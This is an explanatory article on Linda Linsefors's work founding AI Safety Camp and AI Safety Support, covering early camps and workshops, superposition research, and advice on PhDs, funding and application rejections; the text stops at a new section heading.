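# Linda Linsefors's advice on independent research and AI Safety Camp

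## Who is Linda Linsefors, and why did AI Safety Camp begin?

Linda Linsefors is a physicist who began studying AI safety in 2017 and soon afterwards started AI Safety Camp (AISC), a programme in which small teams work on an AI safety project for about three months. Linsefors also co-founded AI Safety Support (AISS), which helped people enter and stay in the field. Since about 2018, Linsefors has advised newcomers, mostly in forum posts and comments. Most of this advice draws on Linsefors's experience of running these projects and of needing similar support.

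AI safety researchers try to ensure that AI systems, especially very capable ones, do what people intend and do not cause large-scale harm. Some work on the mathematics of idealised agents, some run experiments on trained models, and some study policy. Many have worked outside universities and companies, either in small non-profits or as independent researchers living on grants, savings or another job. Part of the reason is historical. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, recalled in the panel discussion *Current Issues in AI Safety* that machine learning researchers were "very hostile to the idea" when they first encountered it about a decade earlier. A student who wanted to write a thesis on AI safety would have had few possible supervisors. Money and pace are also reasons. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation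 FAR.AI, argues that university computer science has the wrong structure for work on the largest models, which requires huge numbers of chips and a team of expensive engineers.

Gleave's point fits 2025 better than 2018, when much of the field's work needed little more than a whiteboard. The field then lacked people with the time to train others. There was also little funding for individuals. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the Long-Term Future Fund's shift towards individual grants to 2020.

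### A physicist looking for colleagues

Linsefors earned a PhD at Université Grenoble Alpes on loop quantum gravity, a theory that applies quantum rules to space and time. In a paper from this earlier career, *Duration of inflation and conditions at the bounce* (2013), Linsefors and the physicist Aurélien Barrau applied the theory to the early universe. In this account, the Big Bang was a bounce from an earlier contraction, and the paper is about how long the rapid expansion afterwards should have lasted.

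By February 2018 Linsefors was working at the Integrated Science Lab in Umeå, Sweden, on tools for analysing how information flows through networks, and had studied AI and AI safety online for about a year. Finding company was harder than finding reading material. Linsefors later pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the careers charity 80,000 Hours all had public reading guides by 2017, and called CHAI's "very useful".

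*The first AI Safety Camp & onwards*, a report that Linsefors co-wrote in June 2018, traces the camp to Linsefors's wish to work alongside AI safety researchers in a supportive setting. In November 2017, Linsefors went to Effective Altruism Global in London, a conference for people trying to do good as effectively as possible, to look for a "multiplayer solution", meaning one that would also help other people with the same problem. Conversations in the corridors led to a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to try doing research together.

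The team came together partly by luck. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student, overheard Linsefors describing the idea at a funder's open office hour and wanted to explore it. Remmelt Ellen, who worked for Effective Altruism Netherlands, met Linsefors at a mutual acquaintance's home, and the two set up a Facebook group and an interest form. Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the group and joined the first call. A core team was in place within a week.

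In their proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), the organisers argued more generally that the field had few experts able to train or organise newcomers, so a camp should use those experts sparingly. Advisers would help choose and shape the projects at the start and comment on drafts at the end. In between, the teams would teach themselves. A suitable question therefore had to be answerable in a short time, close to published work, and divisible among several people. The organisers admitted that this favoured incremental research, but they accepted it because they were partly trying to produce researchers, who could take bigger risks later.

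Linsefors never quite lost the personal motive. In a much later comment, Linsefors described AISC's purpose as starting "worthwhile projects and collaborations that would otherwise not have happened". In another, Linsefors recalled that moving from Sweden to London had led to meeting the person whose guidance made possible Linsefors's first successful grant application. This is one person's experience, but it explains why someone would work so hard to bring strangers together.

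### Gran Canaria, April 2018

The organisers had planned a small pilot in April, for a dozen people in a rented apartment in Las Palmas, and a full camp in July. But 32 people applied, most with strong applications, so the team booked an entire hostel and ran the full camp in April, with three months less to plan it.

They interviewed the applicants and accepted 25, of whom 21 could come. Participants wrote down the topics they wanted to work on and, over a series of calls, split into five teams around the most popular ones. They then prepared online for about six weeks so that nobody would have to spend the camp reading papers. Each team chose how to use this time. Some divided up the reading, while others wrote research proposals and got comments from established researchers such as Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans.

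Participants spent most of the ten days together, from 12 to 22 April, working in their teams. Teams presented their ideas on day four and their results on day ten, and had a half day and a full day off. To help teams get unstuck, the organisers scheduled sessions on days five and six of "research ducking", in which people talk a problem through in pairs, and "Hamming circles", in which a small group helps each member in turn with their most important problem. Two experienced workshop mentors were available to help with personal or team difficulties, but had little to do. In their free time, participants organised yoga, hikes and a talk on the game-playing program AlphaZero.

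The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 for each person who came. MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism gave a little over €6,000 between them, and private donors gave more than €7,000. The cost per person is somewhat understated, since it leaves out some things the organisers paid for themselves and counts their work as free. A separate data sheet, *AISC 1*, has slightly different numbers (31 applicants, 27 accepted, 20 attending, €579 each) and adds feedback from 20 participants. On what looks like a five-point scale, they gave the research sprint 4.5, the preparation phase 3.59, team formation 3.39 and the food 3.3.

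A month after the camp Linsefors and a fellow organiser could report the following:

- The team working on bounded rationality (how agents should reason with limited computing power) had won funding from Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to continue.
- A second team had written a blog post and was preparing to add its code to the Safety Gridworlds, a public set of small test environments for AI safety.
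- A third team was writing a paper.
- At least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more felt more motivated or more confident about research.

The organisers set two targets for the main camp: at least three draft papers that the research community found promising, and at least three participants with funding or a research post within a year. They counted the second as met in under a month, though the only funding they named was Christiano's grant to a single team. They had not yet met the first, but one paper was on the way. These results are good for the money, but they are early and the organisers collected them themselves. Many of the participants were already junior researchers or had already settled on the field, so some would presumably have found funding anyway. The career changes are better evidence that the camp made a difference, but there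 were only two.

The organisers acknowledged that accepting people on condition that they found a team had left everyone uncertain, and that they had tried to choose people, topics and teams at once. They wanted a clearer process next time. One team of five had split in two because its topic was too small for five people, so they recommended a maximum of four. The support sessions had helped a few participants a good deal but had taken time from the working day, so the organisers suggested making them optional and moving them to the evening.

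Finding advisers was a harder problem because senior researchers were slow to reply. If the organisers waited until the topics were fixed, the replies might come too late, but if they wrote earlier, they might ask the wrong specialists. In the end the teams had to approach advisers themselves. The only suggested remedy was to start sooner, which the next organisers were already doing.

Because of the rush, the organisers also sent documents out too fast and compared too few venues. They recorded their lessons in a 14-page internal document. Most of them were exhausted by the end and had no intention of leading a second camp any time soon. The camp continued because several participants took it over and organised the next one, in Prague that October, with the Czech effective altruism association. Linsefors did not organise another camp until the eighth.

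### Blackpool and the unconferences

That summer Linsefors was an intern at MIRI. CHAI (2018) lists Linsefors among the MIRI participants at an August weekend workshop for MIRI and CHAI interns. A year later Linsefors organized two events at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which gave people working on effective altruist projects a cheap place to live. *Two AI Safety events at EA Hotel in August* announced a free workshop for beginners, which MIRI paid for, and then a four-day Technical AI Safety Unconference (TAISU) for people with some background. Participants at an unconference propose and run the sessions themselves.

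The workshop, held from 16 to 19 August 2019, was based on learning by doing. After an optional day on the basics of machine learning, Linsefors and her co-teacher Davide Zagami asked the participants to solve AI safety, deliberately before teaching them much about existing ideas. A participant described the exercise, which Linsefors called "sketching", in *TAISU 2019 Field Report*. People wrote down their assumptions about how AI would become dangerous, looked at what sort of solution those assumptions called for, then changed the assumptions and tried again. The second day was for impromptu talks on whatever people had found they needed to know, and on the third they sketched again.

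The participant had been thinking about AI safety for almost twenty years and still recommended the workshop to senior researchers. In the report's most telling episode, two of the least experienced people there proposed building "compassionate" AI. When the participant worked through what that would require, they ended up rebuilding much of the old argument for "Friendly AI", an early name for AI that is reliably good for people. This is fairly good evidence that the method works as teaching, since beginners reached a serious idea without being given it. It is weaker evidence that the method produces new research. A PhD student in the comments asked whether the workshop was worth the time away from other work. The participant replied that it had helped with problems that had been stuck for months, and guessed that even full-time researchers would gain from one such event a year.

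The workshop filled up, and in *Learning-by-doing AI Safety Research workshop*, Linsefors (2019) promised another for the autumn. No recorded talk by Linsefors has turned up. The closest thing is the machine learning introduction from these workshops, which Linsefors later thought "might have been recorded", but Linsefors did not know where any recording was.

Linsefors ran TAISU as two two-day unconferences back to back. On the third morning the schedule started blank again, and participants filled it with topics that had caught their interest in the first half. Linsefors explained in the comments on the field report that the main aim was to give people time to develop ideas from the first two days. It was also cheap, at a cost price of £10 per person per day. The following year, in a post titled *TAISU*, Linsefors called the event a success and announced a second for May 2020, again in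 Blackpool.

In a February 2023 post, *Project Idea: Lots of Cause-area-specific Online Unconferences*, Linsefors proposed holding many online unconferences, each for people working on one "cause area", the effective altruist term for a problem such as AI safety or global poverty. The earlier events suggest why this might work. In 2018 the Gran Canaria organisers had recommended sessions led by participants, because these let people make up for whatever the organisers had missed. An event without a planned programme also takes less preparation, and holding it online removes the main constraint in Blackpool, which was the number of beds. Virtual AI safety unconferences followed in 2023 and 2024.

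### AI Safety Support, and back to the camp

Linsefors and JJ Hepburn started AISS in 2020 to fill gaps in the support available to early-career researchers. They offered career calls, a long list of resources, and online discussion days twice a month, timed so that people on every continent could attend one. They also matched mentors with mentees. Their rule of thumb was that a third-year PhD student, or an independent researcher with a few publications, knew enough to mentor, because the field was so young that they were already senior to most people in it. Both founders spent most of their working time on AISS and depended on donations. Linsefors later left. In July 2023 Hepburn announced, in *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, that the organisation was on an indefinite pause.

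By then Linsefors was organising AISC again. The camp had moved online, and Linsefors helped to run the eighth, ninth and tenth editions. Money was short throughout. In the December 2023 appeal *Funding case*, the organisers wrote that they had frozen a year's worth of salary for three staff that June and had lost their operations coordinator. The tenth camp still went ahead. In December 2024 the organisers announced that Linsefors would stop organising and stay on as an adviser. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors attributed the decision to restlessness after running the same thing too many times and to having other things to do.

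Linsefors has also researched superposition with Lucius Bushnaq, who had been through AISC. In superposition, a neural network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and letting the features overlap. An earlier post, *Circuits in Superposition*, described how a large network might also compute with these overlapping features, by packing many small networks, or circuits, into one. Linsefors calculated that in one such scheme the noise from the overlaps would grow too much from layer to layer, and Bushnaq suggested a different arrangement.

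They published the corrected theory in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which was out by August 2025. If a network has D neurons in each layer, each circuit needs d of them, and at most z circuits are active at a time, then about D²/(z²d²) circuits fit, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with D, so a network can store far more features than it can compute with. Linsefors also built a small model by hand to check the mathematics, and found that the mathematics left out details that mattered in practice. In the follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, out by December 2025, the two tested the scheme on circuits that each rotate a two-dimensional vector. With 1,000 neurons per layer and four per circuit, they found it hard to fit even about 500 circuits, twice as many as would fit if circuits shared no neurons, before the errors swamped the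 signal.

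## How should a newcomer start doing research, and is a PhD the way in?

In early 2021 AISS surveyed people interested in AI safety about what was holding back their careers, and one question asked for a wish list. Linsefors emailed everyone who had left an address by early March, answering their wishes one by one, and then posted the replies on a public forum. These replies contain Linsefors's most general advice on how to begin.

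One respondent wanted employers to publish detailed lists of the qualifications they look for. Linsefors answered that nobody knows exactly what AI safety research requires, although some people have made educated guesses. She thinks employers care most about whether candidates have their own research ideas, and even internships often require a research proposal. She therefore advises newcomers to learn first what they need to start asking their own questions, and then what they need to answer them.

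This reverses the usual order of a degree, in which students take years of courses before they are asked to come up with a research question. For example, someone who wonders whether a model behaves well only during testing has a reason to learn how training works and how to run an experiment, and can skip many other topics. The 2019 Blackpool workshop also started with questions.

Beginners can't easily tell a good research question from a bad one, as Linsefors partly admitted. Another respondent thought economics had a lot to offer but could see few openings. Linsefors agreed, explained that the field was too young to have an established path, and suggested finding one's own research question, which was hard but something AISS could help with.

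A third respondent just wanted decent pay, job security and to see the results of the work. Linsefors replied that junior researchers don't usually get job security. People who want it should first work in something that pays well, and can later use their savings to support their own research or someone else's. Nobody can promise results either, because a researcher may spend years on a dead end, and even successful work progresses unevenly. Linsefors advised anyone who would be unhappy with this not to do research.

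When a respondent wished for a journal on AI safety, Linsefors recommended the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss work on alignment. Linsefors wrote that peer review "sucks" and that journals don't even have a comment section, though some people Linsefors respects disagree. This is sensible advice for a beginner, because comments on the forum arrive in days and come from people who know the subject. It is worse advice for anyone who wants to become a professor, and when writing about PhDs, Linsefors advised those people to publish as much as they can in the right journals.

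### Help that already existed

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* later compared the answers from academia and industry. Academics more often wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry more often wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. In a comment on that analysis, Linsefors recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents had asked for help that already existed. Linsefors did not remember the exact figure, but put it at "something in the range 20%-70%", and estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Many of them had presumably never spoken to anyone in the field.

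The first wish in Linsefors's replies was for a list of resources, and AISS had one, called "Lots of Links". Linsefors was still maintaining it "sporadically" as of its last dated update, in December 2024. It lists communities, training programmes, reading lists, research agendas, funders and more, and is meant for looking up specific things. Beginners who feel overwhelmed can contact AI Safety Quest, a group that offers guidance, or read only the highlighted links.

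Next to the link to 80,000 Hours' job board, Linsefors also warns readers not to apply for jobs at companies such as OpenAI that develop more capable AI, and not to assume that even their safety jobs are good. Elsewhere on the page, she explains that these companies do valuable safety research but also speed up AI development, which leaves less time to solve the problem.

*List of AI safety newsletters and other resources* called the page great but said it was unfortunate that readers couldn't add to it or comment. By 2026, a bigger problem is that the page is old. Its December 2024 version still lists Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed that April. AISafety.com is now a better place to start because Bryce Robertson and colleagues review its lists on a schedule.

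### A PhD as a job

One of the 2021 wishes was for positions with lower educational requirements, as a stepping stone into research. Linsefors replied, "This is exactly what a PhD is." Linsefors had argued this at greater length in a 2020 post, calling a PhD "an entry level research job". In Linsefors's view, people unsure about doing a PhD should ask whether they want that kind of job, not whether the diploma is worth several years of their life. Linsefors says it obviously isn't, and that someone who only wants the credential can almost certainly find something better to do.

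On this view, what matters in a PhD is what matters in any job, above all the boss. Professors get their posts through research, or sometimes luck, not through skill with people. Linsefors had a good supervisor but had heard of many who never had time, wanted to be first author on a student's work, or chose all the projects. Linsefors advises candidates to ask about these things at the interview, because it is better to discover an unsupportive professor before taking the job, and to talk to the professor's current students. A computer science PhD student commented that AI supervisors normally put their names on every paper, and that this doesn't harm the student because readers assume the student did most of the work.

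Academia also has some peculiarities as an employer:

- Many physicists remember the PhD as their freest time for research, before teaching and bureaucracy took over. Students who treat it as a stepping stone may miss the best part.
- Most people get only one chance. Some universities turn away applicants who already have a PhD, and Linsefors suspected, without being sure, that dropouts struggle to get a second place.
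- Waiting before a PhD usually costs little, except perhaps in mathematics. Leaving academia afterwards is different, because it is very hard to return. Changing subject is hard too.

Linsefors drew on a physics PhD in France and expected most of this to apply in the rest of Europe and Canada, but less so in the United States.

Risto Uuk objected in the comments that credentials do matter. Uuk had looked at European think tanks and found that people with PhDs held nearly 60% of research roles, and a larger share of the senior ones. Uuk asked whether four to six years on a PhD might count for more than the same time spent working up from a junior post. Linsefors replied that almost half of these researchers had no PhD, so anyone who wants to work at a think tank should apply to one directly.

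The reply shows only that a PhD isn't necessary, which doesn't fully answer Uuk's question. But Uuk's figure doesn't show how much a PhD helps, either. People who like research tend to do PhDs, so think tanks would employ many people with PhDs even if nobody there cared about the degree. Measuring its effect would require comparing similar applicants with and without it. The higher share of PhDs in senior posts is some evidence for Uuk, since we would expect it if the degree helped people advance.

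Linsefors gave two reasons to enter academia even when it suits the research badly: to influence other academics and to get paid when nobody else will pay. Otherwise the choice depends on the work, and academia is likely to suit more abstract research better.

### Should more people do one?

Gleave, who has a PhD and enjoyed it, argued in 2024 that people entering AI safety undervalue the degree. The argument is about research leads, Gleave's term for people who come up with research ideas, pick the best and decide what to do when results arrive. (AISC uses the same term for whoever proposes and guides a project.) Gleave recommends that strong engineers who want to carry out other people's ideas take a job on a good team instead.

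The main argument for a PhD is feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so someone working alone learns about twice a year whether an idea was any good. A student who brings a new idea to an experienced supervisor every week gets about fifty opinions a year. An opinion is less useful than a result, but the student also hears the reasoning behind it and can learn to predict what several good researchers would think. Independent researchers rarely get this kind of feedback. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. Independent work is also lonely, which hurts motivation. Linsefors advises beginners to start with their own questions, but this advice doesn't address their need for someone to tell them which questions are bad.

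Gleave conceded that many PhD students have poor mental health, and that a PhD teaches people to get ideas to work but not to judge whether the results matter for safety. One commenter argued that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and that almost any other job is better preparation than a PhD under a bad supervisor. Gleave answered that even a mediocre lab teaches basic habits, such as comparing a result with a baseline and repeating an experiment with different random seeds, and that people without this training often skip these steps.

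*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who began a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and quit, also argues from feedback but reaches the opposite conclusion. A PhD project takes months or years, the student may see the supervisor only once a week, and the supervisor may not know the topic. Companies and non-profits offer more frequent check-ins and a team to learn from, although anyone who follows the warning on "Lots of Links" would rule out many of these companies. Their staff also know which problems are urgent and can use a solution, whereas most academic papers, in this author's opinion, change nothing. Academics also lack computing power and access to the most advanced models. In the comments, the author called this a medium-sized problem, since a university can still test many ideas on smaller models.

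The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both say that a great mentor matters most. Gleave compares a good supervisor with having none, while the critic compares an ordinary supervisor with a good manager. Linsefors's advice to choose a supervisor with great care holds under either comparison. Linsefors and Gleave do disagree about doing a PhD for the sake of a later job. Linsefors advises against it, while Gleave thinks a PhD is the best available training for such a job.

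Gleave estimates that training a research lead takes about five years, which looks unattractive if AI transforms the world within five years and better if it takes ten. A commenter noted that "within ten years" includes next year, so some of the later work may never happen. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good and halved the time left for it, the total would still be one and a half times as large. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has measured the threefold improvement it assumes.

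The critic suggests treating a PhD as an experiment, with a date set in advance for deciding whether to leave. That plan is riskier if, as Linsefors warns, people who leave academia can rarely return. But this is mainly a problem for people who want an academic career, and Transformer reports that companies and non-profits now do a growing share of safety research.

### Advice to a physicist

Linsefors applied all this to a particular case in the discussion of John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that most of the field was "streetlighting", or working where progress is easy rather than where the problem is, like someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. One suggested remedy was to recruit people with the mathematical tools of a physics postdoc.

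A physics PhD student who works on field theory then asked what to do. The student had a record of taking on projects without the right background and working them out, but had no ideas yet for AI research. The student's only lead was MATS, a selective, full-time programme that pairs participants with established mentors and pays a stipend. The student feared that MATS would lead to more streetlighting.

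Linsefors asked whether the student could keep their job but spend its research hours on AI safety instead of quarks, if the employer agreed. Given the state of funding, Linsefors strongly recommended not giving up the income. MATS could be good for exploring, but less so for someone who needed a job or grant straight afterwards, and because it takes three months full-time, it might mean quitting the job. SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme, might fit better. The student could also skip programmes and start reading, perhaps from the list Lucius Bushnaq made after moving from quark physics to AI safety.

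In effect, Linsefors was telling the student to use a PhD as a research grant. A commenter on *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* makes the same point more generally, calling a PhD the easiest source of research money for anyone who doesn't already have one. The plan depends on the supervisor, since a professor who hired a student on a grant to study quarks may well refuse to let them work on something else.

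Others in the discussion disagreed about MATS. One said that because the student was doing physics, even a useless MATS project wouldn't make their work any less useful. Another disagreed, saying the project would use up motivation and hope that could have gone into real research, and would put the student under social pressure to join the streetlighting. Linsefors's answer fell between these views and had the advantage that the student could try it without quitting anything.

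Linsefors also blamed funding for much of the streetlighting. Grants are short, and a researcher who wants another needs visible results quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects. One of its guest managers said it liked to fund people trying out alignment research for about six months, at 70% of what they could earn in industry, with more to follow if the work went well. A researcher on such a grant has to apply again after four or five months, so a problem that shows no progress for a year is a bad choice even if it is the most important one.

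Two people in the discussion supported this from experience. One said that short grants had prolonged a "paper grind", a habit of producing papers instead of learning more deeply. A defender of MATS agreed that new researchers needed a year or two of funding without six-month deadlines. These are anecdotes, but the mechanism is simple and hard to doubt. It is less clear whether longer grants would help overall. Another commenter guessed that sticking too long with a doomed approach had done as much damage as streetlighting, and a short grant at least forces people to stop and reconsider. A PhD doesn't force this, but by Gleave's estimate it pays for three to five years, long enough to try two or more risky agendas.

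### What employers want now

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior people, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations hire people who need little supervision. They put most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or in a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. These count for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

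Linsefors's claim that employers want people with their own ideas only partly holds up. The interviewees valued "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions without constant guidance, and found it the hardest skill to develop. But for now, technical organisations mostly want people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. Most interviewees expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. Her 2021 advice may therefore suit the job market of 2027 better than that of 2025.

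The findings also show a weakness in studying alone, which is that someone who works with nobody has no one to vouch for them, even if they read well and ask good questions. MATS Research has an interest in this conclusion, since its programme supplies mentors who can vouch for people. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, cites separate research by the training organisation BlueDot Impact that also found a shortage of senior researchers. The review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A newcomer who can't get into one can still find collaborators through a part-time project, such as one at AISC.

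80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, supports Linsefors's preference for publishing openly. The leaders urged applicants to put projects, posts and comments where employers could see them. Several thought one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course could be enough, except for technical research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that some government jobs require a law or policy degree, so credentials matter more there. Uuk's objection, which was about policy, is therefore strongest in that field and weaker in technical work.

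### Money for one person

In 2021 Linsefors told people who wanted neither a PhD nor an engineering job to get a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and "make your own path". *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* described the fund as sometimes the only place where people doing technical safety research applied. It closed in August 2026. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. Caleb Parikh's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives several reasons for the closure, including other demands on the managers' time. Another is that grants to individuals, such as independent researchers, were among those that took the most time and created the most legal risk for the fund's parent charity.

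There is much more money in the field than when Linsefors advised the physicist. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Most large funders prefer organisations, but an individual still has several places to apply:

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | What an individual can apply for |
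|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's career programme | Part of about $1 billion | Graduate study, independent study or a career change, at any time |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million | Early-stage projects, in rounds planned for every three months |
| BlueDot Impact | About $4 million | Quick grants for people and new projects |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million at launch | Usually $10,000 to $150,000, at any time |

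The first of these would suit someone like the physicist. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* includes the example of a recent physics PhD who wants six months to study machine learning and work on projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. One past recipient, Bryce Cai, was funded to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety, dropped the original plan when an internship came up, and now works full-time at the organisation that offered it. Coefficient Giving chose which recipients to describe, so Cai's case doesn't show how often such grants lead to jobs.

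Linsefors's bleak view of funding is thus out of date for people who need a few months to change careers, but closer to the truth for those who want to stay independent for years. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, accepts individual applicants, but at its predecessor's average grant its first million dollars would pay for only about two dozen people. In the fund's launch announcement, EA Funds argues that the field now has plenty of ways to train people and too few organisations to employ them, so it mainly hopes to help start new organisations. It also promises quick decisions, because applicants who wait too long for money may have to settle for something safer, such as a PhD.

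## What does a rejected application tell the applicant?

Nearly all fellowships, grants and jobs in AI safety start with an application, and most applications fail. Many effective altruist organisations say they have no time to give rejected applicants personal feedback. In *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback*, Linsefors (2023) discusses the common complaint that reviewers must know why they turned someone down, so writing down the reason should take little extra time.

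Linsefors had often thought the same. But by March 2023, Linsefors had also handled applications for several events, for one job at AISS, and for research leads and team members at AISC, and thought the complaint was fair about only some applications.

### A fixed bar or a fixed number of places

In what Linsefors calls an evaluative application, everyone who clears a fixed bar gets in. The reviewer can judge each application by itself, because a stronger one doesn't raise the bar, and spends most of the time on applications close to the bar. Linsefors hasn't finished evaluating an application until the reason for the yes or no is clear, so that reason is easy to pass on to the applicant.

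A competitive application process has a roughly fixed number of places and often far more applicants. The reviewer skims the applications for the best candidates and reads only those carefully. Linsefors describes coming across someone who seems a bad fit for reasons the reviewer can't quite name. The impression may be wrong, but checking it would take work, and plenty of similarly qualified people raise no such doubt, so the reviewer picks one of them. Most rejections involve less thought than this, because the application didn't stand out.

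The two kinds of rejection differ greatly in strength as evidence. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme and half of them would do well there. If it has 30 places and fills them all with suitable people, it rejects 470 suitable applicants and 500 unsuitable ones. An applicant who thought they had a 50% chance of being suitable should lower that estimate only to about 48%. Now suppose the programme instead accepts everyone above a bar, and its reviewers are right about four applicants in five. They reject 400 unsuitable people and 100 suitable ones, so the same applicant should lower their estimate to 20%.

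Many research fellowships are this selective, and a suitable applicant would have a 35% chance of being rejected by ten such programmes in a row if each chose independently and at random among suitable people. Selection isn't entirely random, so someone with good reason to expect a place among the top 30 learns more from missing it. The decisions aren't fully independent either. Funders copy each other, so several rejections may partly reflect a single opinion. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) describes giving away $1.5 million in small grants. When a promising AI safety project applied, he wondered why the big foundations hadn't already paid for it, and whether he was in a position to overrule them.

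### What to tell people who don't get in

For evaluative applications, Linsefors advises telling people exactly why they didn't get in. Linsefors dislikes giving bad news, and gets over this by imagining being the applicant, who would want to know. For competitive applications, Linsefors thinks individual feedback is often more trouble than it's worth. A vague bad impression is hard to put into words without sounding harsh, and another reviewer probably wouldn't share it. Linsefors instead recommends telling everyone how strong the competition was and what it took to get in this time.

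Tristan Williams, a commenter with long experience of applying, said that good rejections had given the number of places and applicants, described what the successful applications had in common, and suggested something to work on next. An organiser can write such a message once and send it to everybody, so lack of time is a poor reason to leave it out. Another commenter, Richard Möhn, had heard that employers also fear legal trouble, perhaps a discrimination claim over a badly chosen word. Möhn suggested writing "You didn't demonstrate [skill]", because it describes only what the reviewer saw.

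JJ Hepburn, the other founder of AISS, makes the related point that the reviewer has rejected the application, not the person. Hepburn therefore begins rejections with "Your application was not" instead of "You were not". When hiring for one position, Hepburn's team offered a conversation and feedback to everyone who hadn't reached an interview. Some of them would easily have been among the top few candidates if their applications had represented them better. Linsefors thinks individual feedback is seldom worth the trouble in a competitive process, but here it let the reviewers discover their own mistakes, which they couldn't have done by sending everyone a general message.

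Hepburn also says reviewers reject so many good candidates because accepting a bad one causes visible problems, while the organisation usually won't notice any harm from rejecting a good one. Reviewers are also short of time, so in the early stages they look for reasons to say no. Hepburn advises applicants to assume that the reviewer is extremely lazy, won't look up anything unclear, and may never interview them. Hepburn has often rejected people who didn't answer a question fully enough to be judged. Applicants can prepare by reading guides written for reviewers, and after a rejection they should reread what they sent. In Hepburn's experience, applicants undersell themselves far more often than they exaggerate.

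### Better selection or more places?

Linsefors came to a similar view after reading other people's applications. Applicants easily believe they have conveyed much more than they have, because they know everything they left out. Linsefors calls applications "very low bandwidth", meaning they convey very little information.

The easiest remedy is to publish the process and the criteria before people apply. Linsefors received some applications with too little information to judge and others that were needlessly long, and partly blamed the organisers for not explaining what they wanted. Linsefors makes an exception for trick questions, which stop working if applicants know what the reviewer is looking for.

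Linsefors also wanted organisers to spend less effort on selecting applicants and more on making room for them. More accurate selection means more work for everyone, but the same number of people get in. Linsefors sometimes ran an evaluative process even though it probably meant missing some of the best applicants. One event took the first 20 people who met a minimum standard. Another had a somewhat flexible number of places, so Linsefors avoided advertising it too widely and didn't have to turn anyone away for lack of space. Linsefors wanted bigger effective altruism conferences, many more online events, and grant programmes that gave smaller amounts to more people. In a later comment, Linsefors similarly described AISC as investing a little in many people, whereas MATS invests a lot in a few.

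This makes most sense when organisers can easily add a place and a poor choice does little harm, as at an online event. Linsefors didn't extend it to jobs, where organisations should usually avoid risky hires even if they often turn away good people. It's less clear whether it applies to grants, because a small grant can take nearly as much checking as a large one.

In the 2023 post, Linsefors went further and called it "hubris" to focus too much on refining selection, because nobody is good at it. Linsefors then added a note that this was, on reflection, too strong and that the opinion was still unstable. Joseph Lemien, who had recently begun reading about the psychology of hiring, disagreed with the original claim. He said a good process starts with knowing what you want, then working out which traits predict it and how to measure them in applicants. Linsefors agreed that good evaluation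 is sometimes possible and that the claim had been too strong, but had been thinking of research programmes and grants, not hiring for a specific role.

Lemien doubted that the difference was so large. He thought a research programme also has some idea of what success looks like, so its organisers could put their criteria into words instead of relying on gut feeling. As a rough test, he suggested finding out which members of an AISC cohort work on AI safety some years later and how much they contribute, then looking for what the successful people's old applications had in common. He called the idea a bit silly and noted that the cohort would have to be very large to overcome the noise of several years of life.

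The idea is better than he made it sound, but the cohort contains only people the camp accepted, so the comparison can't show whether rejected applicants would have done just as well. Organisers would have to follow up the rejected applicants too. An evaluative process would make this easier, because applicants just above and just below the bar should be much alike, apart from whether they attended. Even then, if one participant in ten went on to a research career, a cohort of 100 would produce only ten successes, too few to reveal much about what predicts them.

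Alexander received 656 applications for his grants. He couldn't judge many of them himself, so he recruited experts. The five who assessed the biology proposals gave ratings that correlated with each other at 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. His own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. The experts evidently saw something in the applications that an intelligent outsider missed, which supports Lemien. But on three proposals one expert gave the highest possible rating and another the lowest, so whether an applicant got funded could depend heavily on who read the proposal.

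Averaging several opinions reduces this luck. If k reviewers' ratings correlate at r, the reliability of their average is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), by a standard formula. For five reviewers at 0.55 this is 0.86, so a second panel of similar experts would have ranked the proposals in much the same order. However, this requires five experts to read every application.

Reviewers who agree can also be wrong. The biology panel recommended one project because they thought its science was sound. A friend of Alexander's who invested in start-ups then asked why the project's earlier backer, known for funding its teams well, wasn't paying this time, and why an impressive executive had disappeared from the project's reports. None of the biologists had been looking for such things. Reviewers can do better than chance, but this takes expertise in more than one field, and a small programme may reasonably put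 that effort into offering extra places instead.

### Writing for a stranger

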